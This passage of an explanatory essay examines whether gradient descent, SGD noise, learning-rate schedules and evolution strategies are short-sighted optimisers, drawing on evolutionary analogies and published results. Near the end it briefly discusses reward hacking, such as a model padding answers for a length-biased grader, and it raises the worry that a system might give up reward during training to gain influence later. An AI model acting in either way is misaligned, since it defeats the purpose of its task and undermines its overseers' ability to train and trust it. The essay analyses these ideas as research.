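- Each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises.
- Individuals do not exchange genes.

Real genomes violate all of these assumptions to some degree. The calculation no longer applies when several mutants are present at once, although frequent recombination can make it valid again by letting each mutation spread or vanish independently of the others.

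One objection is that such a match means very little, because it covers only the average direction of the step. The length can differ, because if the fitter type always wins, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one, whereas gradient descent takes shorter steps as the slope flattens. The noise also differs. If every training example gave the same slope, SGD would have no noise, but mutations would scatter as widely as before. In a genome of a million numbers, only about a thousandth of a typical mutation's length lies along the slope.

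The objection is right that "equivalent" is too strong. Selection of this kind and SGD share a short-sighted update rule with an unbiased average, but populations mostly got round that rule through things the calculation leaves out.

A population of ten million could cross the valley from A to C because it contained all the double mutants at once, whereas a training run has only one candidate. Bet-hedging worked because growth factors multiply, but changes to parameters add up, and a later batch can undo the damage from a bad one. A run can fail completely if its steps are too long, but then an engineer restarts it. The noise in selection depends on the effective population size, while an engineer sets the noise in SGD through the batch size and step length, and can remove it by using all the data for every step.

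### Genes and parameters

Renshaw-Whitman proposes a more detailed comparison in *Fruit of Preterition*. It rests on how small changes in the genome become changes in the organism.

| In evolution | In a neural network |
|---|---|
| Genome | Parameters |
| Traits | Outputs |
| Developmental matrix: how much each gene changes each trait | Jacobian: how much each parameter changes each output |
| G-matrix: how traits vary together because of shared genes | Tangent kernel: how outputs change together because of shared parameters |

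Suppose that one gene raises both height and weight by one unit and another raises only weight. Selection for height alone will then increase weight just as much. Breeders calculate such side effects with an equation published by Lande in 1979, in which the change in average traits is

$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta, \qquad G = J M J^{\top}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of selection on each trait, $J$ is the developmental matrix and $M$ describes how mutations vary. If mutations are equally likely in all directions, $M$ drops out and $G$ is $JJ^{\top}$, which is also the formula for the tangent kernel. Training a network has the same kind of side effect, since a step on a photograph of a cat also changes the network's outputs for photographs of dogs.

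This part of the comparison is ordinary algebra and holds for one small step. Renshaw-Whitman's larger claims concern how $J$ changes over a long period. He thinks that evolution tends to arrange genomes so that easy mutations match the changes that environments keep making, and that networks do something similar when they learn useful features. He reports that the directions in which a network's outputs move together turn about 10,000 times more slowly than their strengths change, but calls this an observation, not a theorem. He hypothesises that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can therefore only strengthen or weaken directions that the network already has. He also suggests that circuits inside a network compete like organisms, but calls this speculative.

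The comparison is less useful for understanding foresight. In biology, long-run pressure on the developmental matrix comes from lineages that cope with recurring changes better than their rivals, but an ordinary training run has no rival lineages. Renshaw-Whitman notes that machine learning has noise in place of environmental change, and lists batch noise and finite-step effects among its sources. Finite-step effects occur even without random noise.

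### What a finite step changes

The purest form of greedy descent, called gradient flow, takes infinitely many infinitely short steps, so it follows the steepest slope at every instant. Real training takes steps of finite length, and each step keeps to the slope it started with even though the slope changes along the way.

Take the loss $L = \tfrac12 x^2$ with a step length of 0.1, starting at $x = 1$. The slope is 1, so one step leads to 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time slows down as the slope flattens and gets only to $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.9048. The finite step goes slightly further, as if it were descending a slightly steeper loss. That steeper loss is

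$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

which comes to $0.525\,x^2$ in the example. Gradient flow on it reaches 0.9003, much closer to 0.9. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin derived this formula for gradient descent on all the data in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). It is an approximation for short steps, and the permitted length depends on how steep the loss is near the starting point.

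The extra term penalises steep places. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because it acts like a penalty that an engineer might add to the loss on purpose. The term is zero wherever the slope is zero, so it cannot favour one minimum of the loss over another of equal depth. It only changes the path to a minimum. With random batches, the effect can also change where training settles.

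### Two batches in a row

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the slopes of the loss on two batches at the starting point. After a step on the first batch, the slope on the second has changed to about $g_2 - \eta H_2 g_1$, where the matrix $H_2$ describes how that slope varies as the parameters move. The two steps together give

$$\theta_2 \;\approx\; \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

If the order of the batches is random, the last term averages to

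$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_2\, g_1 + H_1\, g_2\right) \;=\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

This pushes the parameters in the direction that increases $g_1 \cdot g_2$, which measures how well the two batches' gradients align. A short step on the first batch changes the loss on the second by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so if the product is positive, a short step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other.

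Suppose the losses on the two batches are $2x^2$, which is lowest at 0, and $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The step length is again 0.1. At $x = 3$ the slopes have the same sign (12 and 2), and a step on the first batch lowers the loss on the second from 2 to 0.32. At $x = 0.5$ the slopes have opposite signs (2 and −0.5), and a step on the first batch raises the loss on the second from 0.125 to 0.245.

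The average of the two losses is lowest at $x = 0.2$. With the batches in random order, SGD settles on average at 0.174. The product of the slopes there is −0.57, compared with −0.64 at 0.2, so the two batches conflict a little less. The average loss is 0.4% higher and stays higher for as long as training continues, whereas a search that gave up something now for a later gain would recover that 0.4% at some point. With a step length of 0.01, SGD settles at 0.1976, a tenth as far from the minimum.

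*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives this expansion to explain a method called Reptile. Reptile looks for starting parameters from which a network can learn a new task quickly. It repeatedly picks a task, trains on it for $k$ steps and moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. In the average update, the ordinary slope has a weight of $k$ and the push towards agreement has a weight of $\tfrac12 k(k-1)$ times the step length. The push is therefore zero when $k = 1$ and grows relative to the slope as $k$ increases. The approximation holds only while $k$ times the step length is small.

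The test case was a set of sine waves with random heights and phases. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained to do well on average would learn to output zero and be of little use. After training with Reptile, a network also started near zero but could match a new wave from ten points in 32 steps. Reptile's designers built its update rule to take account of where several steps lead. Ordinary SGD produces a similar push without being designed to, because its second step starts where the first ended.

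It is tempting to regard this push as a small amount of foresight, but gradient flow has it too. If we follow gradient flow on the average loss for the same total time, the term of order $\eta^2$ is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1 \cdot g_2) \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{4}\,\nabla\left(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2\right)$$

The first part is exactly the push towards agreement that SGD has on average, so even a search that follows the steepest slope at every instant has this push. It is extra only compared with a single long step that uses both slopes from the starting point. SGD differs from gradient flow in lacking the second part, and leaving it out has the same effect as adding a penalty on steep batches.

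### The loss that SGD follows on average

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, carried out this calculation for a whole epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. If the data form $m$ batches with losses $L_1$ to $L_m$, and we average over all the orders in which they could come, SGD stays close to gradient flow on

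$$\tilde L \;=\; L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \|\nabla L_k\|^2$$

The penalty depends on the slope of each batch, not only on the overall slope. Suppose a network could settle in either of two places with the same loss. In the first, every batch has a slope of zero. In the second, half the batches have a slope of 1 and half have −1, which cancel out. Gradient descent on all the data doesn't favour either place, but the loss that SGD follows is higher by $\eta/4$ in the second. If a network is large enough to fit every example perfectly, the penalty is zero at a perfect fit, so it doesn't change which solutions are best.

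For small batches, the size of the penalty is roughly proportional to the step length divided by the batch size. Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty matters in practice by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifiers did best on new photographs when trained with a step length of 1/64, which was 16 times the length that best fit the training data. They then used steps of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This improved accuracy on new photographs, and the best weight for the penalty was also 1/64.

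They also tried taking 16 shorter steps in a row on each batch, which fits each batch more thoroughly and weakens the penalty. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, even though the network went through the data the same number of times and received 16 times as many updates.

In these experiments, accuracy improved on new photographs, which the training loss does not measure. This is closer to the benefit of stopping training early than to accepting a worse result now for a better one later. Smith and colleagues add that the penalty may not help with every network or dataset.

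Their proof also requires $m\eta$ to be small, which they call "an extreme approximation". CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so batches of 32 give about 1,560 steps per epoch, and with steps of 1/64, $m\eta$ is about 24. So the proof doesn't cover the settings where training worked best, and the case that the penalty matters there comes from the experiments.

Other update rules have different side effects. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), Adam, a popular method that scales the step for each parameter separately, has a corresponding term that usually makes it harder for slopes to shrink. This suggests that these terms are by-products of how each rule takes its steps rather than a form of foresight. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the formulas above to networks that learn from linked data, and argues that they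 hold however the examples are connected.

### Training at the edge of stability

We have so far assumed steps short enough to go smoothly downhill, but in practice they are often longer. On a bowl with curvature $S$, gradient descent with step length $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta S$ at each step. If $S$ is above $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so the search jumps from one side to the other and ends up higher each time. With a step length of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 210, each jump is 10% larger than the last, and after 50 steps the distance has grown more than a hundredfold.

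Sharpness is the largest curvature of a network's loss at its current parameters. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked it while training networks on all the data at once, which removes the gradient noise. They found that sharpness tends to rise during training as long as it is below the threshold, though nobody knows why. In one network, trained with steps so short that the threshold never mattered, it rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

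With ordinary step lengths, the sharpness soon reaches $2/\eta$. When this happened in a small network with a step length of 0.01, the parameters began to jump back and forth across the steepest direction. The loss kept falling at first because the jumps were small, but it spiked after about 215 steps. It then came down again and continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness stayed near 200, although by the usual theory the run should have failed. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour the edge of stability. When they shortened the steps so that $2/\eta$ rose to 300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at 300.

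A loss with two parameters shows how this can happen:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\, y\, x^2 - y$$

It describes a valley with its floor at $x = 0$. The parameter $y$ is the curvature of the valley's sides, and the floor gets lower as $y$ increases, so descending along the floor leads to sharper places. With a step length of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If gradient descent starts just above it, the following happens:

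| Step | Distance from the valley floor | Sharpness, $y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.5 | −10.3 |
| 6 | 1.42 | 20.7 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 2.28 | 19.9 | 31.6 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 19.3 | −12.8 |

The slope in the direction of $y$ is $\tfrac12 x^2 - 1$. Close to the floor this is negative, so the sharpness $y$ rises. At distances above about 1.41 the slope is positive, because a sharper valley increases the function's value there. Every step then lowers the sharpness. When the sharpness falls below 20, the jumps begin to shrink, and once the search is back within 1.41 of the floor, the sharpness starts to rise again.

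Over these 30 steps of gradient descent, the loss rises a lot and then falls below its starting value. Each step follows the slope at its own starting point and overshoots, although the whole path looks as if it were chosen for the later gain.

### The path beneath the jumps

Real networks have many steep directions, and their jumps are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore studied the average path instead of the individual steps. Let $\bar w$ be the average position, $u$ the steepest direction and $x$ the present distance from the average along $u$. The slope at the actual position is then approximately

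$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \;\approx\; \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12\, x^2\, \nabla S$$

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second causes the jumps, and it averages out because $x$ is positive about as often as it is negative. The third contains $x^2$, which is never negative, so its effect accumulates and steadily lowers the sharpness. Averaging the three terms gives what Cohen and colleagues call a central flow:

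$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. They find it by arguing that the jumps must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising above $2/\eta$, which gives $\sigma^2 = 2$ in the two-parameter example. They also derive a version for several steep directions at once.

The derivation is informal, so its main support comes from experiments. On several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the real path over thousands of steps and correctly predicted the size of the jumps. Gradient flow moved further and further from the real path once training reached the edge of stability.

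Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises. The measured training loss is higher because the parameters are usually on the sides of the valley, while their average stays close to the floor. In the two-parameter example, the jumps add about 20 to the loss on average. Spikes in the training loss are therefore not evidence that gradient descent crosses barriers. Wherever the central flow is accurate, the average position moves downhill throughout, like any greedy search, except that it avoids places where the sharpness would exceed the threshold.

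Avoiding those places slows the descent, because the steepest way down often leads towards them. For a given step length, the central flow lowers the loss no faster than gradient flow would from the same point. Long steps still save time overall. In one of the 2021 experiments, a network needed 3,700 steps when they were short enough to stay below the threshold, but only 1,000 when they were long enough to bring it to the edge of stability. The long steps in a silver schedule also raise the loss for a while and save time overall, but mathematicians planned their timing, whereas here the step length is constant and the jumps limit the sharpness without anyone having planned it.

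Methods that adapt their step lengths come closer to preparing for later steps. Cohen and colleagues find that the jumps push such methods towards gently curved regions, where they can then take longer steps. But the push depends on the size of the present jumps and on how the curvature varies nearby, and it would be the same if no later step followed. Renshaw-Whitman therefore goes too far in writing that the optimiser hunts for flat regions "deliberately".

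Very long steps make the central flow less accurate, and large spikes can too, so we can't use it to rule out that a spike sometimes carries a network into a different valley. Cohen and colleagues found that the penalty on steep slopes slightly improved predictions while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, as Smith and colleagues had expected for steps that long.

In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function that behaves in the same way and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) approaches the problem through bifurcation theory, the study of how a small change in a setting can qualitatively change a system's behaviour. Engineers use random batches in practice,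 and Cohen and colleagues describe finding a counterpart to the central flow for that kind of training as an open question.

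## Does gradient noise make training less short-sighted, or more?

Random batches can change where training ends up, as well as how smoothly it gets there. Growth factors in biology multiply, whereas changes to parameters normally add up. The exception is near a point where the slope is zero on every batch. There, the slope on each batch is roughly proportional to the distance from the point, so each step multiplies that distance by a factor that depends on the batch.

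### A maximum that attracts

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$ and each batch is one example. The loss on an example is $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where the curvature $h$ is 3 or −3.2 with equal chance. A gradient step with learning rate 0.3 multiplies $x$ by $1 - 0.3h$, which is either 0.1 or 1.96.

The average curvature is −0.1, so the average loss is $-0.05x^2$, which is highest at $x = 0$. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies $x$ by 1.03 at each step and moves steadily away from this maximum. SGD also multiplies $x$ by 1.03 on average, but its typical factor per step is the geometric mean:

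$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 1.96} \approx 0.44$$

After ten steps, only about 5% of runs are farther from the maximum than they started, and after 50 steps about one in 22,000 is. The mean keeps growing because those few runs are extremely far away.

Each of these steps lowers the loss on the example it uses. From $x = 1$, a step on an example with $h = 3$ lowers that example's loss from 1.5 to 0.015, and a step on one with $h = -3.2$ lowers it from −1.6 to −6.1. A typical run still ends at the point with the highest average loss.

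The result depends on the step length $\eta$. The two factors multiply to $1 + 0.2\eta - 9.6\eta^2$, which is below 1 only if $\eta$ is above about 0.021. With shorter steps, SGD escapes. It also escapes with steps of 0.3 if each batch contains 20 examples, because averaging reduces the noise.

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, proved that SGD approaches the maximum in problems of this kind whenever the average of $\ln|1 - \eta h|$ is negative. ("Learning rate" is the usual term for step length.) They simulated 2,000 runs with curvatures of 1 and −2 and a step length of 0.8. The distance from the maximum grew by 40% a step on average, but in a typical run it shrank to 0.72 of its value each step, and the runs gathered at the maximum. They then added a term to the loss that creates a minimum on each side of the maximum.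 Many runs started close to one of these minima, but none settled in either.

Ziyin and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden neuron on data in which the same input had the label −1 half the time and 2 the other half. The lowest loss such a network can reach is 2.25, which it gets by outputting 0.5. With a step size of 0.001, training found this solution. With a step size of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended with both weights at zero, where the loss is 2.5. They describe all their constructions as toy examples far from practice.

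In another of these constructions, gradient noise leads SGD to the sharper minima, although researchers often suggest that it leads training to flat ones. The landscape has four minima, and the noise vanishes only at the two sharper ones. If the noise is strong enough and SGD settles at all, it settles in one of those two. They happen to have the lower loss, so the outcome is good. In the earlier example the noise vanished at a maximum, and the outcome was as bad as possible. Noise of this kind favours places where training is stable, whether their loss is high or low.

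### Stochastic collapse

Real networks have many weight settings at which the noise vanishes in some directions. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates and stay identical. With most common activation functions, a neuron whose weights are all zero receives no updates and stays at zero. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one with fewer distinct neurons. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call sets of such weight settings invariant sets, because SGD can't leave one after entering it.

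They also worked out when noise draws training towards an invariant set. For one parameter with the set at $x = 0$, the condition is

$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0, \qquad D(x) = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{slope on one example})$$

where $L''$ is the curvature of the average loss, $B$ is the batch size and $D$ measures the strength of the noise at $x$. In the example above, $L''$ is −0.1 and the variance is $9.61x^2$, so $\tfrac12 D''$ is about $4.8\eta$. The sum is positive if $\eta$ is above 0.021, the same threshold as before. The curvature of the loss pushes $x$ away from zero, but noise that grows quickly with distance can outweigh it.

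Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained on standard sets of small photographs. In many layers they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical weights. Longer steps usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 channels to 512.

The results for batch size fit the theory less well. The condition contains $\eta/B$, so smaller batches should cause more collapse, but changing the batch size had complicated effects that Chen and colleagues did not explain. Also, their condition applies to a continuous approximation to SGD, and in many dimensions it is sufficient for attraction but not necessary.

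Engineers often continue training with long steps after the loss has stopped improving, and then shorten the steps. Collapse may explain why this apparent patience helps. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the training loss and the accuracy on new photographs had both levelled off after 10,000 steps. Networks that continued with long steps well beyond that point nevertheless did better on new photographs once the steps were shortened, and they had fewer independent neurons. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having fewer neurons, because longer training may change other things too.

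Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple linear network that learns from the noisy outputs of another. The data contain patterns of different strengths. While the steps are long, the network can't learn any pattern weaker than $\eta\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ measures the gradient noise. Many weak patterns in a finite dataset are accidents, so ignoring them helps with new data. However, the threshold depends only on strength, so the network also misses real patterns that are weak.

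### Progress that the loss does not show

Noise can also hide progress. This seems to happen when people train language models with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, in which the step length rises briefly at the start, stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly. The more traditional cosine schedule shortens the steps gradually over a run whose length has to be fixed in advance. The loss with WSD stays higher than with a cosine schedule for most of the run, then falls sharply when the steps shorten and often ends lower.

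Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) propose in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the loss of a language model is shaped like a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. Noise keeps pushing the parameters up the sides, while the slope of the floor carries them downstream. Long steps make both movements larger. Shortening the steps lets the parameters settle on the floor, and their progress downstream then shows up in the loss.

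A loss with two parameters is enough to see this:

$$L(x, y) = 5x^2 - 0.1y$$

The river runs along $x = 0$ toward increasing $y$. Suppose training starts on the river at a loss of zero, and batch noise adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3 to the slope in the $x$ direction. The expected losses are as follows.

| Step length | Loss after 200 steps | Loss after 230 steps |
|---|---|---|
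| 0.01 throughout | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 for 200 steps, then 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.18 |

After 200 steps, the runs with long steps look much worse than the run with short steps. They have lowered the river's part of the loss by 0.2, ten times as much as the short-step run, but noise across the valley adds 0.45 to their loss. Thirty short steps remove nearly all of that 0.45.

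The noise contributes nothing to this progress. Without it, the run with steps of 0.1 would have a loss of −0.2 after 200 steps, and its progress would not be hidden. Wen and colleagues also assume in their proofs for SGD that noise acts only across the valley. Progress along the river depends on the total length of the steps, while the loss added by noise is roughly proportional to the current step length. As with the silver schedule, the long-sightedness comes from a plan that people made for the whole run.

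Noise can even slow movement along the river if the valley narrows downstream. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a more general toy loss, $c(y) + \tfrac12 a(y)x^2$, in which the curvature $a$ of the valley's sides can vary along the river. As at the edge of stability, movement across the valley pushes the parameters towards wider places, whether those are upstream or downstream. In the example with steps of 0.1, noise would outweigh the river's slope and push the parameters back upstream if the curvature grew by more than about 25% per unit of $y$. If the valley widened downstream, noise would speed the parameters up.

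### Is there really a river?

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model. They trained it with a constant step length and saved its parameters after 20 and 25 billion tokens, or word fragments. They measured the loss at points along the straight line between the two saved versions. If both versions lie on the sides of a valley, points between them should have a lower loss, and they did. When they instead shortened the steps during the last five billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly all the way along the line.

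They suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable words are. A fact has one right continuation, so a model can keep increasing its confidence with long steps. A phrase such as "I am" has many possible continuations, and the model has to match their probabilities, which needs finer adjustment. To test this, they invented cities whose residents had either very predictable or very varied names, and trained GPT-2 on sentences about them. Shortening the steps lowered the loss more for cities with varied names, with a correlation of 0.39. For cities with predictable names, the model trained with steps of constant length did slightly better.

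Wen and colleagues trained models with 600 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, using either a cosine schedule or their own variant of WSD, and then trained them on another 50 billion. The two schedules can produce similar losses in a single run, but the models that began with the WSD variant had lower losses after the second stage, whichever schedule the researchers used for that stage. A model's current loss was therefore an incomplete guide to how well it would do with further training.

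The same patterns appear in other networks. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the straight-line test on a language model with 160 million parameters and an image classifier with 334,000. Both showed a valley between versions from the constant phase and a smooth descent during the decay. The parameters also moved in steeper directions early in the decay than just before it. Since the image classifier doesn't predict words, the ambiguity of language can't be the only source of such valleys.

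Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, studied the final phase of training in a language model with 210 million parameters. They repeated this phase with the same data in different orders and with different schedules for shortening the steps. Keeping the steps long for more of the phase gave models that differed more from one another, but whose average was better. The best results came from schedules between the extremes of shortening the steps early and late. In a separate test, they averaged the parameters of four models that had gone through the final phase on different data. The averaged models beat the single ones, as one would expect if the single models lie on different sides of a valley, but one longer run on all the data did better still.

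*AMUSE* (2026) describes a more direct test from earlier work. When researchers allowed updates only in the steepest directions, the training loss failed to fall properly, but updates confined to the flatter directions still worked. This fits a loss landscape in which most lasting progress happens along the flatter directions.

None of this proves that the landscape winds like a river, because WSD's characteristic curve also appears in the example above, where the loss is convex. Belloni and colleagues describe a rival explanation by Schaipp and colleagues, who found that the loss curve of a large language model closely resembles a theoretical bound for SGD on convex functions. Belloni and colleagues checked whether real training comes close to the convex setting, and found that the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final solution at nearly every point they sampled. *ScheduleFree+*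 (2026) also warns against picturing a twisting river among ever-changing mountains, since a long convex valley with sides of varying steepness might be enough. In both explanations, long steps make progress that noise hides.

WSD isn't necessarily the best schedule either. In the experiments of *ScheduleFree+*, shortening the steps steadily from start to finish consistently beat WSD when the researchers tuned both for the same run length. WSD's main advantage is that people can decide later when to stop. Schedule-free methods keep a suitable average of past parameters, so they don't need a decay phase. *Through the River* (2025) interprets them as another way of following the river. Momentum may also help mostly through step length. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum allows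 longer steps but doesn't directly speed up movement along the river.

### Tuning steps for the near future

An engineer who compared the runs in the table after 200 steps would choose the short steps. Automatic tuning can lead to the same mistake. In meta-optimisation, a program adjusts the settings of the training procedure, such as the step length, to get the lowest loss after some number of training steps. Each trial takes a lot of computation, so that number is usually small. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this makes the program choose steps that are far too short.

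Their main model is a bowl with noisy slopes. Here is a version with two parameters:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\left(x^2 + 0.01y^2\right)$$

Training starts at $x = 1$ and $y = 20$, where the loss is 2.5. The noise in the slope along $x$ has a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise along $y$. After a step of length $\eta$, the expected value of $x^2$ is

$$(1-\eta)^2\,x^2 + \eta^2$$

The first term is the error that remains, and the second is the error that noise adds. The step also multiplies $y$ by $1 - 0.01\eta$.

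A step of length 1 replaces all the old error in $x$ with an equally large random error. It also lowers the part of the loss that comes from $y$ by 0.040. A step of length 0.52 gives the lowest expected loss immediately afterwards. It lowers the $y$ part by only 0.021, but it halves the $x$ part, which lowers the loss by another 0.25. A greedy optimiser therefore takes the shorter step, and its next step is shorter again for the same reason. By the eleventh step the length is down to 0.12, and $y$ has hardly moved.

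The table compares this greedy schedule with one that takes 450 steps of length 1 and then 50 steps of lengths $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac14$ and so on.

| Steps taken | Loss, greedy schedule | Loss, long steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 1.68 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

The schedule with long steps has the higher loss for the first 17 steps but ends with about a hundredth of the greedy schedule's loss. Each greedy choice is correct for its own horizon, but repeating it leads to a worse result because, at every step, reducing the noise brings an immediate gain and progress along $y$ is too slow to outweigh it.

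Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 parameters and many different curvatures. They compared the greedy schedule with one they had tuned to minimise the loss after 250 steps. Both schedules could vary the momentum as well as the step length.

| How they chose the settings | Expected loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|
| Greedy at every step | 63.86 |
| Best constant settings | 42.19 |
| Tuned for step 250 | 4.25 |

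The greedy schedule did worse than even constant settings. The tuned schedule kept the step length high for about 50 steps before reducing it. Wu and colleagues had to cap its step length, because otherwise the loss grew very large for a while before falling.

Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the tuned one. Momentum explains why it did better than on the smooth bowl from earlier, where greedy step lengths never quite reached the minimum. A method that greedily chooses both step length and momentum on a noise-free bowl makes the same moves as conjugate gradients, a classical method that gets the lowest loss possible for a gradient method at every step. On a bowl with two parameters, it reaches the bottom in two steps. Wu and colleagues proved that greedy step lengths are also the best ones for plain SGD, over any horizon, when the slopes are noisy but the curvature and the noise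 are the same in every direction. The bias arises only with both noise and a mixture of steep and gentle directions, and training a neural network usually involves both.

They found the same bias in real networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they tuned how quickly the step length should fall, looking ahead 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The settings tuned for 100 steps gave a faster start, but after 20,000 steps their training loss was more than a thousand times higher than with the settings tuned for 20,000. The share of misclassified digits differed less.

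In another test, on MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a program adjusted the step length and momentum during training by looking five steps ahead. The program soon cut the step length to a tiny value, whatever its initial value, and training became very slow.

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by removing the noise from the look-ahead, using the same batch for all five steps. The program then chose steps so long that training became unstable, because its forecasts left out noise that was still present in training. The researchers suggest instead using larger batches, which reduce the noise in both training and the forecast, or rescaling the parameters, which can make steep and gentle directions more alike.

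SGD's update rule is equally short-sighted in both schedules. The schedules differ in the horizon of the objective used by the program that sets the step lengths. On the noisy bowl, noise makes that program's short-sightedness far more harmful.

### Noise in the parameters

In SGD, noise gets into the slope. It is also possible to add noise to the parameters themselves, which is how evolution strategies work. These methods make many copies of a network, change the parameters of each copy at random and score the results. They then move the original towards the changes that scored well. With $n$ copies and a performance score $f$ that should go up, a simple version of the rule is

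$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.

If $\sigma$ is tiny, the rule follows the slope of $f$ on average, like selection with tiny mutations. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) points out that evolution strategies don't depend on tiny changes and don't aim to estimate the slope at a single setting of the parameters. With larger changes, the rule climbs a different function, the average score of the whole cloud of copies:

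$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

This can carry a search across a narrow valley. Take a score that rises steadily except for a sharp dip at $x = 1$:

$$f(x) = x - 2e^{-50(x-1)^2}$$

A greedy search that starts at 0 stops at about $x = 0.7$, because crossing the dip would lower its score by about 1.7. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the average score of the cloud is

$$J(x) \approx x - 0.39\,e^{-1.9(x-1)^2}$$

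The dip is now so shallow and wide that $J$ rises everywhere. A search that follows the slope of $J$ passes through the dip without lowering $J$, although the score of its central network falls on the way. The update rule is still greedy, but the noise has changed the objective to one that covers a wider region.

The same averaging would flatten a narrow peak, so if the dip were a spike of the same size, the cloud would pass over the best solution nearby. The method favours networks that still work after random damage, like the digital organisms that survived on flat parts of their landscape. That is useful if robustness matters, but it isn't the same as looking further ahead.

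Evolution strategies can also account for distant rewards more simply. They need only one score per copy, so the score can cover a whole game or a long task. The horizon then depends on how long each trial lasts, and the method doesn't have to match rewards to individual actions. But a single score contains little information about millions or billions of parameters, so many researchers assumed the method would not work for large language models.

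In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. They report better performance than with reinforcement learning, the usual method for training on rewards. They also claim that training was more stable, handled long tasks with delayed rewards better, and led to less reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

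Smoothing the objective might reduce reward hacking, because a trick that works only with very precise parameters gets a high score in few of the copies and so adds little to the average. But many tricks don't need precise parameters. If a grader gives longer answers higher scores, a model can earn more reward by writing more, and small random changes to its parameters won't stop it. The average would then favour the trick as much as the original score does.

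A convincing check would compare the two methods at the same level of reward. A proxy may cause harm only under heavy optimisation, so a method can seem to resist hacking just because it has optimised the reward less. The check would also have to include reward hacks that still work after random changes to the parameters, because the smoothing argument gives no reason to expect protection from those.

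## Can short-sighted training produce a system that plans ahead?

Gradient descent can train a chess program to plan many moves ahead, because the objective covers whole games. It is less obvious whether training can produce a system that plans beyond the horizon of its objective. AI safety researchers worry in particular that such a system could give up reward during training to have more influence later.

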